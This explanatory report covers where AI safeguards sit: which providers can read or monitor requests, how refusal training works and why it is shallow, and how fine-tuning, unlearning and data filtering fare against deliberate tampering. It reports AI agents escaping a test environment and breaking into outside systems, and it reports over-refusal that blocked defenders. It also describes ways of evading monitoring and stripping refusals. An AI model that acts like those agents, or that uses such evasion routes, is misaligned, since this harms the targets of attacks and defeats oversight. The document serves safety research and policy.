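# AI safeguards in model weights and in hosted services, and the use that no provider monitors

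## What happens when someone uses an AI model, and who can see it?

AI safeguards are measures that make it harder to get dangerous help from an AI model, such as working attack software or instructions for making a weapon. Developers build some of them into the model during training, and every copy of the model includes these. Others are separate from the model: filters that check requests, staff who look into suspicious accounts, and limits on how much one customer may ask. These work only while a company runs the model for its customers. Anyone can now download a capable model and run it themselves, so some AI use has only the built-in protections and nobody monitoring it. How much AI use happens this way, and how should developers, providers and governments divide their safety effort as a result?

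### Weights, inference and tokens

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The organisation that trains the model, its developer, adjusts the weights over and over, first until the model predicts text well and then until it answers people usefully. Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

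Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Software first splits the request into tokens, which are pieces of text that are often part of a word. The computer passes the tokens through the model's weights to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The developer doesn't have to be involved in any of these steps. In ordinary set-ups, the request has to be in readable form in the memory of the machine that does the arithmetic, so whoever controls that machine can read the request.

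Weights can also be changed after the main training by fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific purpose, usually on far fewer examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes. Developers use similar methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can use fine-tuning to undo refusal training.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so people can use it only through a provider, a company that runs a model for customers whether or not it trained the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the term as imprecise because their developers don't usually release the training data or code.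 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag between open-weight models and the leading closed models at less than a year.

### One request, six routes

Suppose someone pastes in code that exploits a known flaw in email-server software and asks a model to make it work reliably. A security tester or a criminal might send this request. A provider has two ways to catch the criminal. Live screening automatically checks each request as the provider's machines process it. Retained review searches stored records for patterns across requests, sessions or accounts.

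OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and owns the app. The model may refuse a request, but there are also other checks. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave, and trained staff then read flagged conversations in context. The staff can close the account, ban the same person's other accounts and, where they see an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police. Google uses chats with its Gemini apps for protection, with help from human reviewers, even when the user has turned off the setting that saves activity. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keeps for up to two years the consumer chats that its systems flag as violations, and keeps the classifier scores for those chats for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*

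Businesses and programmers usually reach the same models through an API, a connection over which their own software sends requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and answers. If the attack-code request comes through an app that another firm built, that firm can read and log it too. The model's developer may then know only which firm's account sent the request, not who typed it.

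The user may instead get a closed model from a cloud company, which runs it in its own data centres. The developer then usually sees nothing. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models this way and states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft itself filters requests in real time, selects samples for review when its software finds signs of recurring abuse, lets authorised employees read flagged material, and can suspend the customer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs models on its Bedrock service in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

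What AWS keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that, for OpenAI's closed models, AWS holds traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it holds all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps no prompts or answers for Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer chooses. So AWS can have a record of the attack-code request if a customer sends it to Claude Fable 5, but not if the same customer sends it to Claude Opus 4.8.

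One company may also bill the customer for a model that another company runs. Anthropic offers Claude through two AWS products, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Retention has been compulsory for its most capable models since June 2026, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the records stay with AWS if the customer uses Bedrock and go to Anthropic if the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS. Claude is a similar exception on Microsoft's cloud, where, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, it runs on infrastructure that Anthropic manages while Microsoft handles identity and billing.

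Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Requests still pass through the provider's machines, so a classifier can block them and the provider can close the account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the standard checks under ZDR cover each interaction separately, although the company has begun to add automated checks across interactions. If the user splits the attack code into thirty harmless-looking questions, no employee can later review them together.

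With an open-weight model, companies that had no part in the training can run it for customers. The developer, perhaps in another country, sees none of the requests. The outside provider could do everything that OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but practice varies a good deal:

- Fireworks' *Zero data retention* describes a default under which prompts and answers for open models exist only in working memory while the company processes them, or for some minutes longer if it caches them. Fireworks logs metadata such as the number of tokens. Some of its services do store content.
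- Together AI may monitor use to check compliance with its terms, but a user can switch on ZDR in the account settings. OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it has approved.
- Databricks, which hosts the Kimi family of models, may cut off a customer immediately on reasonable suspicion of a breach.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, sorts those providers into ones that keep no data, ones that keep data only to prevent abuse, and the rest. A single cloud provider can also have different rules for open and closed models. For example, AWS's rule on retaining flagged traffic for OpenAI models excludes gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025.

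A user who wants no provider in between can self-host the model, for example by renting a server with suitable chips, copying the weights onto it and running the model there. The company that owns the server knows who pays and how much computing the customer rents. It physically controls the machine, but it doesn't handle the requests and ordinarily runs no software that reads them. It can end the rental. Together AI, which rents out clusters of chips as well as running models, reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or pose a credible risk of harm. But to use that right against the person with the attack code, a server company would probably need a tip from someone else, such as the owner of an email server under attack.

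Finally, smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop or phone, even with the network switched off, and the user has no account that a provider could close. AI Bloks, a small company whose software downloads models to the user's own device or data centre, states that it has no access to the user's data in such cases unless the user chooses to share some. Companies may self-host too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* names the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake among early partners that explored uses such as running the models on their own premises for data security. An employer that does this can log and filter what its staff ask, but nobody outside the firm can.

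| Route | Who can read the request | Live screening, which can block it | Retained review, which needs a record | Who can cut the user off | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Live and retained |
| Closed model from a cloud company | Cloud company; usually not the developer | Cloud company | Cloud company, for some models | Cloud company | Hidden from the developer, but another provider monitors |
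| Closed model under ZDR | Provider's systems, during processing | Provider | None, with narrow exceptions | Provider | Live only |
| Open-weight model from an outside provider | Outside provider; not the developer | Outside provider, if it chooses | Outside provider, if it keeps records | Outside provider | Hidden from the developer, but another provider could monitor |
| Self-hosting on rented servers | User | User only | User only | Server company, without seeing requests | None |
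| Laptop or phone | User | User only | User only | Nobody | None |

### Hidden from the developer, or from everyone

Much AI use is invisible to the model's developer but still monitored by someone else. When someone uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI cannot see the request, but Microsoft screens it and may review it. Use is unmonitored only when nobody but the user screens it or can review it.

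When an outside provider hosts an open-weight model but runs no classifier and keeps no records, the use is unmonitored, although the provider could change that with new software and new terms. No company can do so when the model runs on a private laptop. An estimate of unmonitored use will be too high if it counts all open-weight use, because some outside providers do check, and too low if it assumes that every hosted request is monitored.

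Unmonitored use is also not necessarily harmful. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Defenders also have reasons to use a model that no provider restricts, and a count of unmonitored requests includes their requests.

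### Why it matters where a safeguard sits

Researchers sort safeguards roughly along these lines. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, separates interventions on the model (filtering the training data, and later training) from interventions in deployment (monitoring and access control), with evaluations before release as a further level. A copy of the weights includes the effects of interventions on the model, but monitoring and access control need somebody to operate them.

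In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it would have had no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already had. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss model card* that after release it could neither add protections nor revoke access, and that some businesses would have to rebuild the protections that come with its hosted products.

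A developer can publish a filter together with the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they call such a filter trivial to disable. It is a separate program, and a user who doesn't want it can choose not to run it. Removing a protection from the weights takes at least some work, but the person doing it has their own copy of the model and can try as often as they like without anyone noticing. A provider that discovers a new way around its safeguards can change its classifier for every customer at once or restrict a single account, but only within the systems it controls.

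Researchers have to estimate how much AI use no provider monitors. No central log records what people ask of self-hosted models, and Casper and colleagues count the difficulty of tracking these models' spread and use among the main obstacles to managing the risk. Download counts are a poor substitute because one download may serve a company with a million customers, another may never be used, and an automated system may download the same file every time it starts. Whether most AI use is unmonitored could also depend on the unit of measurement, since a phone that runs a model to answer short questions all day adds many requests to the total but few tokens, hardly any computing power and no spending on a provider.

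## Which protections are stored in the weights?

The best-known protection in a model's weights is refusal training.

### How a model comes to refuse

Suppose a publisher wants a model to chat with readers about a new detective novel without giving away the murderer. The training data included the novel, so the model can name the culprit. A reader asks who did it. Before refusal training, say, the model has a 95% chance of starting to answer and a 5% chance of starting to decline. (These probabilities, and the ones that follow for this novel, are invented.)

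Refusal training often starts with example answers. People write questions about the ending of a detective story and pair each with a reply such as "I'd rather not spoil it, but I can tell you about the detective." Software goes through each reply token by token, adjusting the weights to make the next token in the example more probable. After a few hundred examples, the model's chance of declining such a question might be 60%. The effect usually spreads to questions that weren't in the examples, because the same weights produce all the answers.

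Preference comparisons come next. The model writes two replies to the same question, and a person or another model picks the better one. Here they would pick a reply that declines over one that names the murderer. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate reward model, which scores each reply. If two replies' scores differ by d, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^−d), which gives about 88% for a difference of 2.

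In reinforcement learning, the model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. In theory, training to completion multiplies the odds of declining by e^(d/β), where d is how much higher the reward model scores declining than complying. With starting odds of 60 to 40, d = 2 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 55, so the odds become about 82 to 1 and the model declines about 99% of the time. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the comparisons.

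The model can still name the murderer because no stage removed the name from the weights. Training only made that reply improbable for questions like the ones it covered, and rewording a question can change the probability a lot. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a test of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same.

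### Refusal, good conduct and missing knowledge

The weights can also hold broader dispositions, such as honesty and staying within the task. An honest model tells the reader that it is withholding the ending instead of naming a false culprit. If the publisher also lets it tidy some files, a model that stays within the task leaves the others alone.

Another protection is for the weights to lack the dangerous knowledge. A model trained on a detective novel without its last chapter could guess at the murderer but wouldn't know who it was. Developers try to keep models from knowing about subjects such as biological weapons by filtering the training data, or by further training that suppresses what the model knows.

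These protections help against different problems:

| What the weights hold | Malicious user | Careless user | Model acting badly on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to refuse | Stops casual attempts, but not someone who keeps rewording the request or changes the weights | Helps when the request looks dangerous | Helps little, because there may be no harmful request to refuse |
| Honesty and staying within the task | Helps little, because the user sets the task | Helps against false answers, overreach and instructions planted by others | The main protection in the weights |
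| Absence of dangerous knowledge | Helps unless the user can supply the knowledge | Helps in that subject only | Limits what the model can do in that subject, but doesn't make it behave |

The last column matters more as people use models as agents, which take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face was working as an agent. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Training a model to refuse requests from criminals does little in such cases, because the model isn't acting on a criminal's request.

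Staying within the task also protects users from third parties. An attacker may hide instructions in an email, hoping that an agent which reads the user's inbox will follow them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports a test of this in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model that CAISI judged probably the most capable of its kind at its release in June 2026. CAISI planted hostile instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly available attacks, and none ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software instead searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. So an open-weight model can have fairly useful protection against such attacks with no provider involved, though this isn't the norm.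 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a new tracker of how models behave as agents found wide differences between them, with open-weight models faring worst.

Missing knowledge is the only one of these protections that doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do, but leaving knowledge out also makes the model less useful. As Hadley points out, a system that can reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, and that competence made the system worth building. Developers therefore tend to leave most of the knowledge in and train the model not to share it.

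### Why refusal is a thin layer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identified where in a reply refusal training has its effect. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, open-weight models from Meta and Google. The refusal-trained Llama began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

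The researchers then began the replies of the versions without refusal training with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of instructions to which Llama gave harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text contains many refusals, so a model can continue one without being trained to refuse. Refusal training can therefore produce good test results by changing little more than the first few words of a reply.

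To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured how far the trained and untrained versions differed at each token of a harmful reply. Their measure, KL divergence, is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the trained version and q is its probability in the untrained version. It is zero if the two versions agree. In the detective example, training raised the chance that a reply opens by declining from 5% to 99%, a divergence of about 2.9. If a reply has already started to name the murderer, and the untrained version gives the right name a probability of 90% and the trained version 88%, the divergence at that point is only about 0.002. In the real models too, the differences were much larger in the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful reply is under way, the trained model is not much more likely to stop than the untrained one.

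Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to gaps in the training. People who write example answers don't naturally write replies that begin by helping and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the training has almost nothing to correct. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals, which made it more robust against several common attacks.

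Later work suggests that a model can carry a usable internal warning signal even while it continues to write harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, as they produced such text. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through the reply and read the activations at that point. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless content more clearly as the reply went on.

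*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, and tries to make use of this. The method trains a model to assess the request and reach an explicit decision before it replies. The trained and untrained versions then differed throughout the assessment, most around the decision and less and less afterwards. Refusal no longer depends on a couple of stock opening words. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can try to change the assessment too.

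### The gap between trained and unprotected behaviour

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) examined how much refusal training restricts models by comparing models as their developers released them with copies whose refusals the researchers had disabled. The comparison covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

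They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, but they are about subjects close to weapons and attacks. To measure willingness, the researchers used 1,111 open-ended harmful requests. They multiplied the share of questions a model got right by the share of harmful requests it went along with, and called the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in this product between the released model and the unprotected copy. For biology, one set of Llama copies gives these results:

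| Llama 3 model, by number of weights | Questions right, as released | Harmful requests answered, as released | Harmful requests answered, refusals disabled | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. It dipped at 70 billion weights only because that model already answered more harmful requests before its refusals were disabled. Disabling the refusals left the share of right answers almost unchanged at every size, which is good evidence that refusal training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. A developer who tests only the released version could therefore conclude that a 405-billion-weight model is about as safe as a 1-billion-weight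 one.

Qwen's gap widened with model size partly because the larger models knew more and partly because they refused more by default. As released, the smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the harmful biology requests, so there was very little protection to remove. The largest complied with 21% as released and 92% after the researchers disabled its refusals.

The exact values call for some caution, because a model that agrees to everything but knows nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that biology questions are only a stand-in for the ability to help make a weapon. They also tested only two families of models, neither of which was trained to resist tampering.

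Refusals can also disappear by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama on safe replies only, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work, the share of harmful biology requests that it answered rose from 0% to as much as 86%. A company that does this may not notice the change, and neither will the customers who use its version.

### Default behaviour when nobody is watching

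The safety gap measures what a person can get by changing the model. Most people who run an open-weight model probably install an app or download the official file and never change the model. On a private laptop, the model's default response is the only safeguard when someone asks in a rage how to hurt a neighbour, or when a teenager asks about self-harm. The default response also matters on a hosted service whose provider runs no classifier.

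Ordinary users also have little reason to look for a version without refusals, because models seldom refuse their requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 4.3%. The collection leaves out prompts marked as toxic, so these figures reflect everyday use and don't measure how the models handle dangerous requests.

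A model can avoid unsafe replies without refusing many harmless prompts, but not every developer releases models that do. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 unmodified open-weight models on four sets of prompts. On one set, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe replies to 29.7% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B did so for 0.16% and refused only 0.8% of the harmless ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the rate of unsafe replies had almost no correlation with the rate of refusing harmless prompts. Models from the same family behaved alike across generations and sizes, which suggests that this behavior depends on the developer's choices in training.

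A good score on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a good score on another, though. The same Qwen model that did so well here complied with 43% of the harmful biology requests in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues.

In 2026 several groups compared default refusals in open-weight and closed models, and the closed ones usually refused more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Kimi K3, a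 more capable Chinese open-weight model, also helped with exploits and attacks without refusing when the British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Comparing downloaded models with hosted services can't show that closed models have safer weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no filter, but tested the American models through their hosted services, with the companies' classifiers switched on. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for models, deliberately uses a similar set-up to simulate what a motivated person would meet in practice. This is a fair way to compare products, but to compare weights, a tester has to know whether the model refused the request or a separate system blocked it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both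 images and text, counts the two separately. None of the open models it tested showed a working safety filter, and they failed to refuse unsafe requests.

More refusals don't always mean more protection. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with prompts about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the prompts in their standard form, including 91.7% of the benign ones. DeepSeek R1 refused none. Amazon's closed model Nova Pro refused 0.6%, the same as the open-weight Mistral Large 3. *CyberDualEval* (2026) found that five of seven closed models refused every request to write an exploit or demonstrate a flaw, even in 157 lower-risk cases.

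Closed models do not always refuse more than open ones. In Tech Against Terrorism's test of 23 open-weight and four closed models, the safest were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. Hadley concludes that "open against closed is not the fault line". Refusals also varied greatly by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. The difference between developers may be shrinking. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer stock refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more.

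## Can built-in protections survive deliberate modification?

People who have a model's weights can change its default behaviour. Casper and colleagues, who survey 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. At best, a developer can ensure that this takes a lot of fine-tuning and data.

### Tamper resistance as a cost

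Tamper resistance is the degree to which a protection in the weights survives deliberate changes, and the natural way to measure it is by the resources needed to remove the protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls a safeguard tamper-resistant if removing it takes substantial resources. The person removing it needs data that teaches the missing ability, computing power to train on that data, and the skill to run the training without ruining the model.

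That cost matters only relative to the cost of getting the same ability another way. Suppose it takes $5,000 to restore a dangerous ability to a protected model. If another developer gives away an equally capable model without the protection, the $5,000 barrier stops nobody. If the only alternative is to train a new model for $10 million, the barrier may stop many people. A protection that is valuable in the most capable open-weight model can therefore be worthless in one that is a year behind.

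The cost of removing a model's safeguards only has to be paid once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mostly to well-resourced groups. But it adds that one modified copy can then spread to a large number of users. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $5,000 to modify, the cost is $5 per user. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

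### The training objective

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, describe two aims for a defence: the model should stay harmless after an attack and stay useful for harmless tasks. A developer who wants both could look for the weights θ that maximise

U(θ) − λ × max H(a(θ)), with the maximum taken over every attack a in a set A.

- U(θ) is useful performance, such as the share of ordinary test questions the model gets right.
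- a is one way of tampering, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, and a(θ) is the set of weights that results.
- H is harmful performance, such as the share of dangerous requests that the altered model answers well.
- A is the set of attacks that the developer simulates. Taking the maximum means that only the most successful attack counts.
- λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

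Suppose one model scores 0.80 on useful tasks and 0.85 on harmful ones after the worst attack, while a second scores 0.75 and 0.30. With λ = 1, the totals are −0.05 and 0.45, so the developer should prefer the second model. With λ = 0.05, they are about 0.76 and 0.74, so the developer should prefer the first. Ordinary refusal training amounts to using a set A in which the only "attack" is to leave the model unchanged, so it's no surprise that the trained refusals don't withstand real attacks.

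Training for this objective can fail if a real attacker uses a method that isn't in A, or uses a method from A for longer than the developer simulated. A model can also get a low H by becoming bad at everything, which is why U has to be in the formula.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training is designed to make built-in protections survive deliberate modification. In one well-known method, TAR, the software copies the current weights, attacks the copy with a short run of harmful fine-tuning, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have less effect, while further training on harmless material keeps the model useful. The cycle repeats many times with different simulated attacks.

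Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because earlier tests of such defences could not be compared with one another. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, mostly with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. The nine kinds of tampering ranged from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attempts to remove refusals. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

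None of the defences held. For every one of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. Two defences had some effect, TAR and CRL, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harm score after the worst attack | General knowledge score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
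| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR reduced harm modestly, but the model lost more than half of its general knowledge score. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. CRL kept the model useful but gave it almost no protection against malicious attacks. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, after which the average harm score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.

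Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with much the same outcome. The defences did better against a weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With its settings tuned for the purpose, the Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's score fell only to 0.41. Such methods might protect a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but they won't stop someone who means to remove the safeguards.

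Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In preliminary tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harm score of 0.93 under one of the attacks, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion.

Researchers have repeatedly defeated published defences of this kind. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other teams' tests the best defences last for several hundred fine-tuning steps.

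### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. The developer collects text on that subject and text on other subjects, then trains the model to do badly on the first set while doing as well as before on the second. One version, circuit breaking, changes the activations that harmful text produces so that they no longer resemble the original ones. In the detective novel example, it would scramble the model's processing whenever a question touched on the murderer.

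Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, known as unlearning, may leave that knowledge in the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. They compared individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model, before and after unlearning. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If so, an attacker only needs to undo whatever hides it, which takes far less data than teaching the model the subject again.

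Casper and colleagues leave open whether this kind of training can ever deeply remove knowledge. They suggest running it for much longer, or during the main training, but point out that there may be fundamental limits to what a developer can do once the model has learned something.

### Filtering the training data

One way to protect a model is to leave dangerous material out of its training data, so that later modification has nothing to uncover. The most thorough public test of this idea in language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all of the data and others on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats.

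The filter had two stages. First, software checked each document against a list of technical terms and passed any with fewer than two of them, which let through about 92% of the main training data. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then classify the rest by whether they were really about the dangerous subject. This second stage took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the main model. For the main training data, the researchers chose a stricter rule and dropped every document the word list caught, which removed 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless. For the final phase of training, they compared this rule with the two-stage filter.

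To see what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers threw out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate, harder test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in physical common sense, reading comprehension, everyday reasoning or knowledge outside biology.

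The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't change what the filtered models knew about biological threats, but it quickly stopped circuit breaking from working. Ordinary companies that adapt a filtered model therefore can't accidentally bring back the missing knowledge, because the model never learned it.

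The financial barrier looks low, though. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs less than $100, if suitable data is at hand. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't very much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more.

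The researchers saw the cost of collecting data as a more promising barrier. They had a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from the team behind WMDP, which reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material, rather than a harmless stand-in, might find it even harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good the data has to be. If a rough collection of published papers works nearly as well as an expert's selection, most of this barrier disappears.

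### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in biology with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of scientific papers, asking each question with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, models trained on filtered data did well, as did the model trained on unfiltered data.

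Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the model's ability to use the abstract. Combining it with filtering also protected against several other attacks better than either method alone, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack.

How much this weakness matters depends on how much the model helps. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model, so the model may add little. But experts find and interpret technical papers better than novices do, and an unfiltered model might have the same advantage over a filtered one. If it does, filtering would still protect against a novice who gives a filtered model a search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

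O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology instead of only leaving it ignorant. They had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the false versions into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing extra protection, and fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

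### When the missing data is public

Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open-weight models that work with biological sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. To test how well this protection lasts, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. These models learn by filling in hidden pieces of a protein's sequence, and researchers use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does.

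The filter made the models worse at viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect on viral proteins grew with the size of the model. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance with fewer than 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in the original training. Computing for this fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. At the same hourly price, it would cost roughly $14 for the model with 650 million weights and little more than $1 for the one with 150 million.

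These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public. The big difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that data may be the main expense there. The experiment also measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

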